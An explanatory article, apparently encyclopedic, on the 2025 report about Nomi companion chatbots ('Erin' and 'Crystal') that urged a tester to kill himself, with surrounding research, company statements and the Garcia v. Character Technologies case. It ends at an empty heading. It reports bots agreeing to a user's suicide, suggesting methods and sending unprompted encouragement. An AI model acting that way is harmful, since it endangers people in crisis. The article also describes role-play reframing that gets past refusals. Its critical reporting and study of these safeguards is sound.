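# MIT Technology Review's 2025 report on a Nomi chatbot that urged a user's suicide

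## Nomi and its maker before the report

Nomi is an app on which people talk to an artificial friend or partner. On 6 February 2025, MIT Technology Review published Eileen Guo's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, about Nomi user Al Nowatzki, whose AI girlfriend "Erin" had produced messages urging him to kill himself and suggesting methods. Nowatzki was testing the chatbot and was not at risk. Other chatbots had raised suicide with users before, but Guo reported that researchers and critics thought this case stood out because the instructions were so explicit and the company replied that it did not want to "censor" the bot.

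### How a companion chatbot works

Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, with a lasting personality and a memory of past conversations. Besides Nomi, examples include Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid. By April 2025 there were more than 100 such services, according to University of Sydney researcher Raffaele Ciriello in *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism*, which draws on Ciriello's research into AI companions.

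Each one runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce a likely continuation of a conversation. The model takes in all the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A general assistant such as ChatGPT works the same way. Much of what turns such a model into a companion is extra text that the company's software supplies along with the user's latest message.

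The persona is part of that text. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide page from Australia's online safety regulator, describes how a user creates one. The user names the Nomi (people call each bot "a Nomi"), chooses its gender and picks a relationship: friendship, romantic, mentor or custom. The user then chooses key traits such as affectionate, confident, flirty or shy, which cannot be changed later, and adds a backstory and a face from a gallery of generated images. In systems of this kind, the model usually receives the persona as a written description and continues the conversation as a character of that description might. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, spent a month in 2024 with 18 AI friends on six apps, including Nomi. He knew that the technology was very similar to ChatGPT's, but said in *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends* (2024), an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he hosts with the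 journalist Casey Newton, that a name, a face and a backstory made the conversations feel different.

A language model alone retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so a chatbot needs a separate system for memory. Such systems usually store details of past conversations and add the relevant ones to the model's input when the user sends a new message. This lets a Nomi ask about a user's sick parent weeks later. It also means that any story the user and the bot have built up together, however odd, continues to shape the replies.

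Companies also train the model further, a step known as fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model towards a particular manner. They can do this with past conversations, and with people's reactions: someone marks which of several replies is better, and the training makes replies of that sort more likely. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a 2026 report built on companies' answers to formal notices, records that Nomi's maker, Glimpse AI, used both methods between July and September 2025. It drew on each user's history and on all users' histories together. (eSafety did not test the companies' answers.)

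Training of this kind has side effects. Roose asked why bots set up as platonic friends kept making advances. Alex Cardinell, Glimpse AI's founder and chief executive, answered that a company might train a model never to reject a user's romantic overtures, because it wants the user to feel loved. If that inclination goes a few steps further, the model starts making overtures of its own. The same reasoning seems to apply to agreement in general. If training rewards a model for warmth and for going along with the user's story, there is no obvious point at which the model would stop.

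It is a little unclear who built Nomi's underlying model. Cardinell told the reviewer Nadeem Sarwar, in Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps*, that Nomi had an in-house model trained on the company's own data. Roose said on Hard Fork that he understood many companion companies took open-source models such as Meta's and adjusted them. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Glimpse AI told eSafety that it did no initial training on its proprietary model. That implies that by 2025 "in-house" meant fine-tuning a model someone else had trained.

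### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is any measure that stops or redirects harmful output. A company can build one into the model's training or standing instructions, or add one that checks what the user or the bot writes.

The company can act earliest in training, by filtering harmful material out of the training text and rewarding good replies to people in distress. What the model learns this way affects every conversation. But training only changes how likely each reply is, and it can also add risks. eSafety warns about companies that fine-tune on users' conversations without first removing the harmful ones.

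A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation and that sets its role, tone and limits. Developers can quickly add an instruction never to encourage self-harm. But the model receives that instruction along with the persona, the stored memories and perhaps months of shared fiction, which also influence its next reply.

A check on the user's messages is separate software that examines each message before the model answers. It may use a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as self-harm. Each company decides how to handle a flagged message. Character.AI told eSafety it responds to certain terms about suicide and self-harm with a crisis referral, an automatic message pointing the user to help. Chai, another companion company, said it passes flagged messages to a different model, trained to reply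 that the message is inappropriate.

The same tools can also check the bot's replies and block a reply before the user sees it. This check is needed when the user has written nothing alarming, or nothing at all. Nomi's proactive messaging feature lets a bot write to the user unprompted, in which case there is no new user message to check.

Training and standing instructions work through the model, so they are only as dependable as its output. Checks on messages and replies run outside the model and can work the same way whatever character the bot is playing, but they can raise false alarms. A word list cannot distinguish someone planning suicide from someone grieving a death by suicide, and a classifier will also get some of these cases wrong. Glimpse AI relied heavily on the model, telling eSafety that a well-trained language model learns to detect distress without a separate tool.

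### A small company with a devoted following

NeuronFeed's *Nomi AI*, an entry in a start-up directory, lists Glimpse AI as founded in 2023 and based in Baltimore, Maryland. The founding year is consistent with Roose's remark in May 2024 that the app was about a year old. Guo reported that the company was self-funded, and the company told eSafety that it had seven staff in September 2025.

The number of Nomi users is harder to establish. Guo cited a market intelligence firm's figures of 120,000 downloads for Nomi and 51 million for Character.AI, the market leader, which was by then being sued over a teenager's suicide. Yet Roose had spoken of hundreds of thousands of Nomi users nine months earlier, and Ciriello found more than 100,000 downloads on Google's Android store alone. Nomi also runs in a web browser without a download, so 120,000 is probably an undercount of its users. Only a very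 large undercount would change the comparison with Character.AI.

Newer figures are scarce. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 0.3% had ever used Nomi and 5% had used Character.AI. The Nomi share is about six children, too few to show much more than that the app was still minor and had some users below its minimum age of 18.

People who used Nomi used it a lot, for an average of 41 minutes a day according to Guo. Cardinell had told Newton that active users spent "multiple hours per day", but admitted having no exact number. The two figures may cover different groups, since "active" can exclude people who try an app and stop using it.

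Nomi made its money from subscriptions. Digital Trends put the price at about $100 a year, and in April 2025 people could send 50 messages a day for free. Nomi carried no advertising, and Cardinell argued that this put the company on the user's side, especially on privacy, because it had no interest in tracking anyone. A subscription business still gains when its customers grow attached, and Roose raised the suspicion that some companion apps steer people towards romance for that reason. Cardinell replied with the explanation about training side effects given above.

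### "Memory and a soul"

On its website, Glimpse AI described a Nomi as "an AI companion with memory and a soul". In its App Store listing, as of November 2026, the company described companions "so brimming with personality, they feel alive", claimed they had "human-level long term memory", and told prospective users they would feel "truly valued and loved". The company also writes that a Nomi's tone in the voice feature will vary as its emotions change.

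Roose raised with Cardinell the common objection that people shouldn't attribute human qualities to a system that predicts the next word. Cardinell replied that people are themselves only brains run by neurons, and asked why it should matter whether a human or an AI was at the other end as long as the user came away better off. This reply is about the benefit to the user, and leaves open whether the bot has human qualities and whether a user who believes it does will give more weight to what it writes.

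The company also used freedom as a selling point. Ciriello quotes its statement that Nomi is built on freedom of expression and that AI can live up to its potential only if it stays "unfiltered and uncensored". Cardinell told Digital Trends that a company does not come into your bedroom to tell you how to behave with a human partner, and that it should not impose its moral opinions on your private conversations with an AI either. Nomi allowed erotic role-play, which several competitors forbade. The app still had some restrictions, such as not generating sexually explicit pictures.

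Guo found that many users on Reddit and the chat platform Discord praised the bots' emotional intelligence and spontaneity, and preferred their unfiltered conversations to those on rival apps. One App Store reviewer liked being able to write violent and sexual stories and edit what the bots remembered. Another, whose 12-year marriage had ended and who wasn't interested in dating, compared the app to playing The Sims and mentioned having to make an effort to stop talking to it.

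Cardinell described more serious uses on Hard Fork. Some people were exploring a part of themselves they had told no one about, such as being gay or bisexual. Carers turned to a Nomi when they felt they had worn out their friends' sympathy. Others were divorced or widowed, and one had stage-four cancer. Most users chose the romantic setting, though Cardinell thought they wanted a companion that could also be a friend or mentor when needed. Cardinell chose these examples as Nomi's chief executive, but Sarwar's experience at Digital Trends was similar. Sarwar modelled a Nomi on someone who had died of cancer, and within a week of daily conversations felt comforted and could write things that had been impossible to say while that person was alive.

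In one session, Sarwar began an innocent role-play and then typed little more than "go on" about a dozen times. By the end, the bot was narrating a violent attack on another person. When Sarwar objected, it apologised and went back to asking about Sarwar's day. The attack was fictional and put Sarwar in no danger, but the role-play had turned violent without a jailbreak (a deliberate attempt to make the model produce what its maker meant it to refuse).

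### What Cardinell said about self-harm

Nine months before Guo's story, Roose and Newton asked Cardinell what Nomi's limits were. Cardinell said that the company tried to instil a "moral code" in its bots to steer users in a generally good direction, and that it preferred this to a list of banned subjects because a list could block conversations that help people. One user had told Cardinell that they were abused as a child and had never mentioned it to anyone before talking to a Nomi. Cardinell said that some things were off limits but did not name them ("you can probably guess what they are"), and said that the company trusted the AI to make the right call in each situation.

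Newton then asked what happens when a user tells a Nomi about thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell said the company again trusted the Nomi to read the situation, helped by its memory of past conversations, which might show whether the cause was stress at work or a mental health problem. He opposed scripted messages because the user would recognise them as "corporate speak" and no longer feel that the companion was replying. He was fine with a Nomi giving out a helpline number in character. In other cases, he said, the right response might be to hug the user and promise that everything would be okay, as he had done for a partner in a past relationship.

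The argument has some merit, since a person who has just confided in a companion may well take a canned message as a rebuff. But it depends on the model judging the situation correctly, and Cardinell offered no evidence of how often it did. Newton found it "kind of absurd" to put staying in character first, and did not accept the comparison with a partner. A human can notice that someone has begun to make a plan, and can step in, but Newton did not think an AI was in a position to do that.

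Cardinell conceded that there was a good argument for displaying help outside the Nomi's reply, so that the bot could answer in character while the app showed the user resources. This kind of crisis referral would avoid his own objection, since users would not mistake the notice for the companion's words. More than a year later, according to the company's answers to eSafety, Nomi still did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages.

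## What the chatbots said, and how it came to light

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old from Minnesota, makes a podcast called Basilisk Chatbot Theatre, in which he gives dramatic readings of his conversations with large language models. He pushes the models into absurd situations to see what they produce, and he told Guo he does this partly to "mark off the dangerous spots". Four episodes were about Erin, his first AI girlfriend, which he created with his wife's consent.

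In late January 2025 a conversation with Erin ended with instructions for suicide, and Nowatzki posted screenshots of it on Nomi's Discord server. A volunteer moderator took the post down because of its subject and suggested he write to the company's support desk. He did, and later gave Guo the screenshots and his correspondence with the company.

Guo showed the screenshots to Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the case against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Character.AI had argued that the boy's last conversation with its bot did not mention suicide. Jain answered that people can understand what someone means without hearing the word. Erin's messages, by contrast, discussed suicide openly and went on to methods, which Jain found "really incredible".

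### The conversation with Erin

Nowatzki had been talking to Erin for five months by then. He had set the relationship to romantic, chosen traits related to intellectual conversation and sex, and given the bot interests that included Dungeons & Dragons, food, reading and philosophy. None of the settings Guo lists relates to death or self-harm, so the subject must have come from the conversation.

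Nowatzki led Erin through a series of scenarios he called "completely absurd", which produced a love triangle between him, Erin and another woman. He then introduced violence by telling the bot that the other woman had shot and killed it. Erin replied that it could not continue the conversation because it was dead. This is the closest Erin comes to refusing in Guo's account, and its reason came from the plot. When Nowatzki wrote that he could hear Erin's voice in the wind and instructed it to communicate from the afterlife, the bot started talking again.

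Nowatzki then wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was. Within the story this could pass for grief, but it is also a fairly clear hint at suicide. The bot, speaking as Erin, replied, "I think you should do that." To make his meaning clear, he said that he would be killing himself. The bot agreed and suggested methods, which, by Guo's account, he had not yet asked for.

He then pressed lightly for specifics, and Erin listed options and compared their merits. When he wrote that his courage was failing and asked for more direct encouragement, Erin's reply opened with a stage direction ("I gaze into the distance, my voice low and solemn"), then addressed him by name and told him to kill himself.

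Most people will remember that last message best, but it is also the one Nowatzki worked hardest to get. The bot's response to his clarification is probably more damaging, because he had only stated what he meant, in words that even a simple keyword filter would have flagged, and the bot continued. Nowatzki told Guo that he "never reached a limit."

Other outlets lost some of this order when they retold the story. In *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré wrote that Erin, from the afterlife, began encouraging suicide so that the two could be together. In Nowatzki's own account, he was the first to write of joining Erin. Harrison Dupré did point out that Nowatzki seemed to have introduced the violence, but still thought it alarming that a companion bot would encourage a user's suicide, given how attached many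 users become.

### Crystal, on default settings

Nowatzki mostly stopped talking to Erin after that. In early February he repeated the experiment with a new Nomi, Crystal, which he left on its default settings. He wanted to see whether the "ridiculous narrative" had caused the result, or perhaps the relationship type, traits and interests he had chosen. He told the bot about feelings of despair and thoughts of suicide, and he says it was recommending methods within six prompts.

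He had again raised the subject himself. But he did not have a five-month history with Crystal, and he does not mention a murder or a girlfriend waiting in the afterlife.

Nowatzki also turned on proactive messaging, then a new feature. eSafety describes it as an optional setting that lets a Nomi "carry out an activity" while the user is away and then send a message about it. When Nowatzki opened the app the next day, he found two messages from Crystal. The first, sent that morning, said that it knew what he was planning, that it fully supported his decision, and that he should kill himself. The second praised his courage and told him not to second-guess himself as he got closer to acting.

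These messages are harder to blame on the tester than anything Erin wrote. Nowatzki had raised the topic the day before and turned the feature on, but he had not asked for encouragement that morning, whereas he had asked Erin for it. The second message was written as if the plan had progressed since the first, though he had apparently sent no news. A person in real danger who had closed the app and begun to feel better would have received the same two notifications.

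The dates are slightly uncertain. Guo places the Erin conversation in late January and the Crystal test in early February, but also writes that a few weeks separated them. *Incident 1041* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 21 January. If Erin produced the instructions that day, a test in the first days of February came about two weeks later. The company had probably received Nowatzki's complaint by then, though Guo does not date it.

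### Earlier reports from Nomi users

Guo also found that several users had reported on Nomi's Discord server, since at least 2023, that bots had brought up suicide. In November 2023, one user wrote that a Nomi "went all in" on a suicide pact and promised to kill the user first if the user could not go through with it. When the user pressed the bot further, it backed down, asked whether the user had been joking, and said not to do it.

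Digital Trends reported a similar story from another user, whose Nomi began acting out its own suicide, unprompted, during an erotic role-play.

These accounts are limited evidence because they come from unnamed people, the conversations leading up to the messages are missing, and the person who posted about the pact did not answer Guo's request for comment. It is unclear who first proposed the pact. Still, Nowatzki was evidently not the only user whose Nomi discussed suicide, and the 2023 post came more than a year before his experiment.

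### "A 'yes-and' machine"

Nowatzki explained the chatbot's behaviour to Guo by saying, "It's a 'yes-and' machine." The phrase comes from improvised theatre, where a performer accepts what a partner has established and adds to it. He said that if he announced he was suicidal, the bot would answer "Oh, great!" because it gives that answer to everything.

This fits how companion chatbots work, since the likely continuation of a scene usually accepts what has already happened in it. Erin, for example, claimed to be too dead to talk. In that conversation, staying in character and agreeing with the user both led the chatbot to encourage suicide, because in the story the user's death would reunite the couple in the afterlife.

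Crystal had no such story to follow, so agreement alone may have been enough to produce its messages. Apart from its subject, the second proactive message reads like one you might send a friend before an exam or a job interview. The model seems to have learned supportive language and applied it to whatever the user said he was going to do.

The rest of the explanation is that nothing outside the role-play interrupted it. In Guo's account, no block or crisis referral cut off either conversation, and Nowatzki's complaint asked the company to add both safeguards. Without them, only the model playing the girlfriend could have stopped the exchange.

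But Nowatzki exaggerated when he said the bot agrees with everything. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through five companion apps in November 2025 and told the bots they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply began, "Wait, please don't go!" This was a single message, sent ten months after the Erin conversation, but it shows that a Nomi could oppose what a user planned to do. An affectionate character would plead with someone threatening to leave, and one would expect it to do the same with someone threatening suicide. That makes Crystal's messages stranger than the "yes-and" account suggests.

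Research on Replika also shows that how readily it agrees varies with the subject. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the app with simulated users who had different mental health problems. When one described a harmful nightly habit for coping with flashbacks, Replika offered to "help you keep this going", which is almost exactly "yes-and". Yet the rate of harmful responses was 26.6% for the persona with an eating disorder, 6.2% in scenarios about self-harm as a way of coping, and zero in the scenarios written specifically for the persona with an anxiety disorder.

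A few users got a Nomi to back down. The bot in the suicide pact did so under questioning, and the one that had turned violent with the Digital Trends reviewer apologised as soon as the reviewer objected. These responses may be more agreement with the user rather than a safety feature, since a user who sounds alarmed prompts the bot to calm things down. If so, they would help least with people who have made up their minds, because those people wouldn't sound alarmed.

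Amy Marsh, a sexologist and early tester of Nomi, gave Digital Trends a different explanation. She said the chatbot's basic purpose is to keep the conversation going. That explains why Erin kept talking after the character had died, but it is a weaker explanation for why the chatbot urged suicide, since the user's death would end the conversation.

### How much two conversations can show

The Crystal test is the strongest part of Nowatzki's evidence. It weakens the idea that the absurd plot or Erin's persona produced the result. It also weakens the company's claim that such users are manipulating the bot, because telling a companion about despair is ordinary use. However, Nowatzki ran both tests himself, so he knew what had worked the first time and was looking for the same result. He followed no fixed script, and Guo does not reproduce the six prompts, so readers cannot tell how strongly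 they led the bot.

The evidence for what the bots wrote is screenshots that Nowatzki selected. They are probably genuine. Guo's story included two sets of them, and in the replies Guo quotes, the company defended its approach without disputing that its bots had written the messages. But the screenshots leave out what came before and after. For the Erin conversation, that means five months of shared fiction, which the app's memory could have fed into the bot's replies.

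The two tests also don't show how often a Nomi would fail this way. If Nowatzki made only these two attempts and a Nomi would fail in one such conversation out of four, he would see two failures in a row about 6% of the time. The true rate could also be close to 100%. Either rate would apply only to conversations with someone probing for this failure, and a user who never mentions suicide might never see anything like it.

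Other researchers have counted such failures on other chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages in which real users had expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The sample is small, but unlike Nowatzki's screenshots, it includes conversations that went well.

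The best comparison for companion apps is a much larger simulation by Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), reported in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. A language model played six kinds of user at two stages, having suicidal thoughts or actively planning suicide, and the researchers kept ten conversations for every combination of user, stage and chatbot set-up. Another model scored the replies.

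In 170 of the 240 planning-stage conversations with companion apps, the bot glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave harmful instructions. The companion apps also made far fewer crisis referrals than the general assistants (5.4% against 82.9%). The users were simulated, the scoring model may be biased, and Nomi was not among the apps. Even so, researchers who repeatedly tested two of Nomi's competitors often saw the behaviour Nowatzki reported, which makes it less likely that his result was a fluke.

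Liao and colleagues write that their simulation data cannot separate the effects of training, system prompts, product design and other controls on the bots' behaviour. Nowatzki's tests cannot separate them either, so "yes-and" is a plausible description of the behaviour, but its cause is unconfirmed.

Nowatzki was not in a crisis, so his experiment also could not show how such messages affect someone who is. He told Guo that it was still "a weird feeling" to see a months-long conversation end that way, and he worried about how it might affect someone more vulnerable. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at the MIT Media Lab, told Guo that a user's psychological profile is a big predictor of whether an interaction with an AI goes badly. Pataranutaporn said a conversation like Nowatzki's could be the nudge that leads someone who already has depression to take their own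 life.

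## The company's reply and the argument over censorship

The Discord moderator who removed Nowatzki's screenshots had sent him to the support desk, where he filed a ticket asking for a "hard stop for these bots" whenever someone mentioned suicide or anything that sounded like it. "At the VERY LEAST", he wrote, the company should attach a message about 988, the US suicide and crisis line, to each response.

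A customer support specialist replied that Glimpse AI did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts" but also cared about "the seriousness of suicide awareness". In the reply as Guo quotes it, the specialist neither agrees to anything nor clearly refuses.

Nowatzki was bothered that the company described a chatbot in human terms. "These bots are not beings with thoughts and feelings," he wrote back, and he saw nothing wrong with censoring them. He would have expected the company to worry more about lawsuits and its users' well-being than about giving its bots "illusory 'agency'". The specialist did not respond, and Nowatzki told Guo that he never got an answer to his request that the company take suicide more seriously. He could not take part in the Discord chat for a week, and nobody told him why. The screenshots he had posted there may have been the reason.

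### The email to MIT Technology Review

An unnamed company representative later made a fuller argument in an email to Guo. The passages Guo quotes do not mention censorship. The representative wrote that suicide has "no simple answers" and that the company would be using the perfect answer if it had one. The representative argued that "simple word blocks" and blindly rejecting any conversation on a sensitive topic had "severe consequences of their own", and said Glimpse AI preferred to keep teaching the AI "to actively listen and care about the user".

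The representative wrote of Nowatzki's case that "malicious users" could still try to get round Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts". The company said it welcomed white hat reports, which come from people who look for weaknesses so that they can be fixed, and would use them to harden the bots against being "socially engineered". Social engineering normally means tricking a person into giving something away, so the email still described the bot as if it were a person, much as the support desk had.

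Guo had sent Cardinell more specific questions, asking what the company had done, if anything, about Nowatzki's conversation and earlier complaints, whether it allowed its bots to discuss suicide and self-harm, and whether it had any other guardrails. Cardinell did not answer. The representative did not explain what the "prosocial instincts" were or respond directly about the earlier reports on Discord. The company also did not comment on Crystal's unprompted messages or the risks of proactive messaging. Without those answers, people outside Glimpse AI could not tell whether teaching the bot to care was a serious safety programme or a description of its friendly tone.

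### The case against blocking

The email's objection to word blocks is a fair reply to Nowatzki's request for a hard stop. A filter that reacts to anything sounding like suicide would cut off people who had finally decided to tell someone how they felt. Clinicians also have good reason to keep such conversations going. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues cite research showing that asking patients about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

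In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call the harm caused by a chatbot's sudden refusal "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They compare such a refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which the profession regards as abandonment. A user who trusts the bot may feel rejected or ashamed, and may be less willing to look for help afterwards. Their argument is conceptual, and its main example is one anonymous social media post. However, *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, also notes cases in which models ended conversations about suicide without explanation and left users feeling abandoned or disoriented.

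A larger example is Replika, whose maker introduced filters in 2023 that shut down erotic role-play, according to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* Some users had relied on their companions for years, and the reaction was so severe that moderators of a Replika forum posted crisis hotlines. The filters dealt with sex, not suicide, but the reaction shows how badly a sudden block can affect people who are attached to a bot.

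Judd and colleagues come closest to measuring withdrawal in conversations about suicide risk. In July 2025 they had 43 US therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, one per message. The therapists put each disclosure into their own words, then marked the model's reply before writing the next message.

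The model nearly always expressed sympathy and nearly always told the client to seek support, but only 14% of the 829 replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem. *New Sentio Research*, a summary from Sentio University, where most of the researchers work, says, "The model hears you, says something kind, and then closes the door." The invitations became rarer as the disclosures accumulated, and by the seventh message the model was about a sixth as likely to offer one as it had been at the start.

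This supports the company's claim that backing away from people in distress is also a failure. But the researchers tested only one model, and the therapists compared its replies with clinical guidelines rather than measuring their effect on real users. The result also raises a doubt about Glimpse AI's preferred solution, because the researchers describe no word filter in their set-up, so the model probably learned to withdraw during training.

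### Whether teaching a bot to care is enough

The best-known evidence that a companion chatbot can help comes from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that at least once it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

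These accounts should be taken seriously, but they cannot show what would have happened without the app. Maples and colleagues recruited from a list of Replika users, so they were unlikely to hear from anyone who had stopped using the app and could not hear from anyone who had died. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, rated the survey as a high concern for bias. 404 Media also found Replika users who had posted screenshots of their bots encouraging suicide.

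The survey supports Nomi's approach less than it first appears to. The students answered in late 2021, when Replika combined generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists. It also referred users to crisis lines as soon as they typed keywords about suicide, depression or abuse. The 30 students therefore credited Replika with helping them even though it had this keyword-triggered referral.

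Newer evidence is mixed. *It happened to be the perfect thing* reports interviews with 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health, many of whom described better moods and less anxiety. Some called the effect life-changing. The participants had chosen to use AI this way and most were satisfied with it, so the interviews provide little evidence of how often it goes wrong.

Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed 11 studies. In one, developers had built a chatbot around an established method of crisis intervention, and it did well on all six measures, including emotional support and safety. In another, none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots gave an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. It seems possible to train a chatbot to handle these conversations, but Glimpse AI mentioned no comparable clinical method in the replies Guo quotes.

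A bot can also sound caring without having understood the user. In one of the simulations by Liao and colleagues, a user said she was about to act on her plan, and Replika replied with what amounted to a warm goodnight and no crisis referral. The same reply would have been kind in almost any other conversation.

### Whose speech is it?

Jain told Guo that what Nomi called censorship was just guardrails, which Jain considers basic to AI safety. Jain also rejected the idea that AI is a sentient being people can manage but never quite tame, because it contradicts what is known about how developers program these models.

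Jonathan May, a researcher at the University of Southern California who has worked on empathetic chatbots, objected to the company's language. "The attempt to ascribe 'self' to a model is irresponsible," May said, adding that the slogan about "memory and a soul" went far beyond the industry norm. Guo reports that experts worry such language makes a violent message more dangerous, presumably because a user will take an instruction to die more seriously if it seems to come from someone who knows and loves them.

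The support desk applied the free-speech argument to the bot, which is the weakest version of that argument. Cardinell's earlier defence of unfiltered AI was about the user's private life and is harder to dismiss. An adult may have good reasons for wanting to talk about death without a company interrupting, and a hard stop would prevent that. But a user can be free to talk about suicide without the bot recommending it. That freedom also does not justify Crystal sending encouragement to someone who had closed the app.

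### A referral does not have to end the conversation

When someone expresses suicidal thoughts on social media or types them into Google, an automatic message often appears saying where to get help. "I think these are simple things that can be implemented," Pataranutaporn said. Such a message blocks nothing, so the company's case against word blocks does not apply to it. In what Guo quotes of its two replies, the company does not explain why Nomi could not show one, and Cardinell had already conceded on Hard Fork that there was a good argument for showing help outside the bot's reply.

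Other chatbots now routinely give referrals and carry on talking. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots, run in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. After the user turned the help down, every chatbot except the three that pressed hardest for outside help offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of its replies. In one exchange, Claude Opus 5 listed crisis lines, the user said they would rather keep talking to it, and it answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

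Nepal and colleagues gave the models no system prompt, so the referrals probably came from training. That partly supports Glimpse AI's position, because it suggests that a well-trained model can recognise a plain disclosure almost every time. But these models had no persona to maintain and no months of role-play with the user. The companion apps in Liao and colleagues' simulations gave far fewer referrals than general assistants did.

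A referral is also only a first step. Nepal and colleagues found that, in at least half of their conversations, eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the user refused once. Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help included a question about what was keeping them from it.

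Ni and Yang propose an alternative to abrupt refusal that keeps both the safety rule and the referral. In their design, the software flags a risky message without ending the conversation. The bot acknowledges the user's distress, explains in plain language that a rule limits what it can do, and offers choices such as a calming exercise or planning a call to a helpline. They have not tested this design, but it shows that someone can share the company's worry about rejection and still want a safeguard.

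### The "malicious users" argument

The claim that Nowatzki manipulated the bot has some merit for Erin, whose story he had steered, but much less for Crystal, which he left on its default settings and which wrote to him unprompted. The word "malicious" also seems wrong, because he reported the first failure to the company.

Even Erin's case is less clear than the company implied. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes tests in which chatbots generally refused explicit requests for harmful information. In one study, however, most of them provided it when the tester recast the question as hypothetical or academic, even though the tester had begun by saying they were at high risk. The review notes that ordinary users might reframe a conversation similarly. A lonely person who had spent months in a shared story could reach a scene like Erin's without trying to get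 around a guardrail. Although a determined user may get past any guardrail, it can still protect people who aren't trying to.

### The same argument in court

Jain was already facing a more developed free-speech argument in court. In October 2024, Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had become attached to a bot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

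Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case on First Amendment free speech grounds. *Free speech or culpable conduct*, an analysis by the Washington think tank AEI, describes two of the company's arguments. The company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive what its bots produce. Because this second argument relies on the users' rights, it does not depend on whether a chatbot has thoughts.

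The Free Speech Center at MTSU reports that lawyers for the developers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida nevertheless let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a lawsuit. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller once challenged a law on behalf of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its bots to video game characters, which courts protect, but had not explained why words a language model strings together are speech. In a footnote, she added that a chatbot is not a "person" and the Bill of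 Rights does not protect it.

Conway also treated the app as a product, which meant Garcia could sue over defects in it, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, Nomi's lack of a crisis referral would probably count as a matter of design, while Erin's messages would raise the harder question about speech. (The order itself is only about Character.AI.)

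Goldman, a law professor, criticized the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that strings of words are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking. Goldman also thought the line between an app's defects and its ideas was illusory, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman called the footnote a strawman because nobody in the case had claimed rights for the bot. Glimpse AI's support desk had come closer to claiming rights for a bot. FIRE, a free-speech group, describes Conway's First Amendment analysis as "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

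Goldman expected the company to argue the point again later in the case, but it settled first. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with several families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The terms were undisclosed, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By July, Character.AI was describing "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits, in a statement to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *'Social media on steroids'* (2026). Garcia's case therefore ended without a final ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

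The First Amendment limits the government, including the courts, but does not prevent a company from restricting its own chatbot. Character.AI itself announced in October 2025, while the lawsuits were ongoing, that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Glimpse AI could have added a helpline message at any time without giving up a legal right.

### The press reaction

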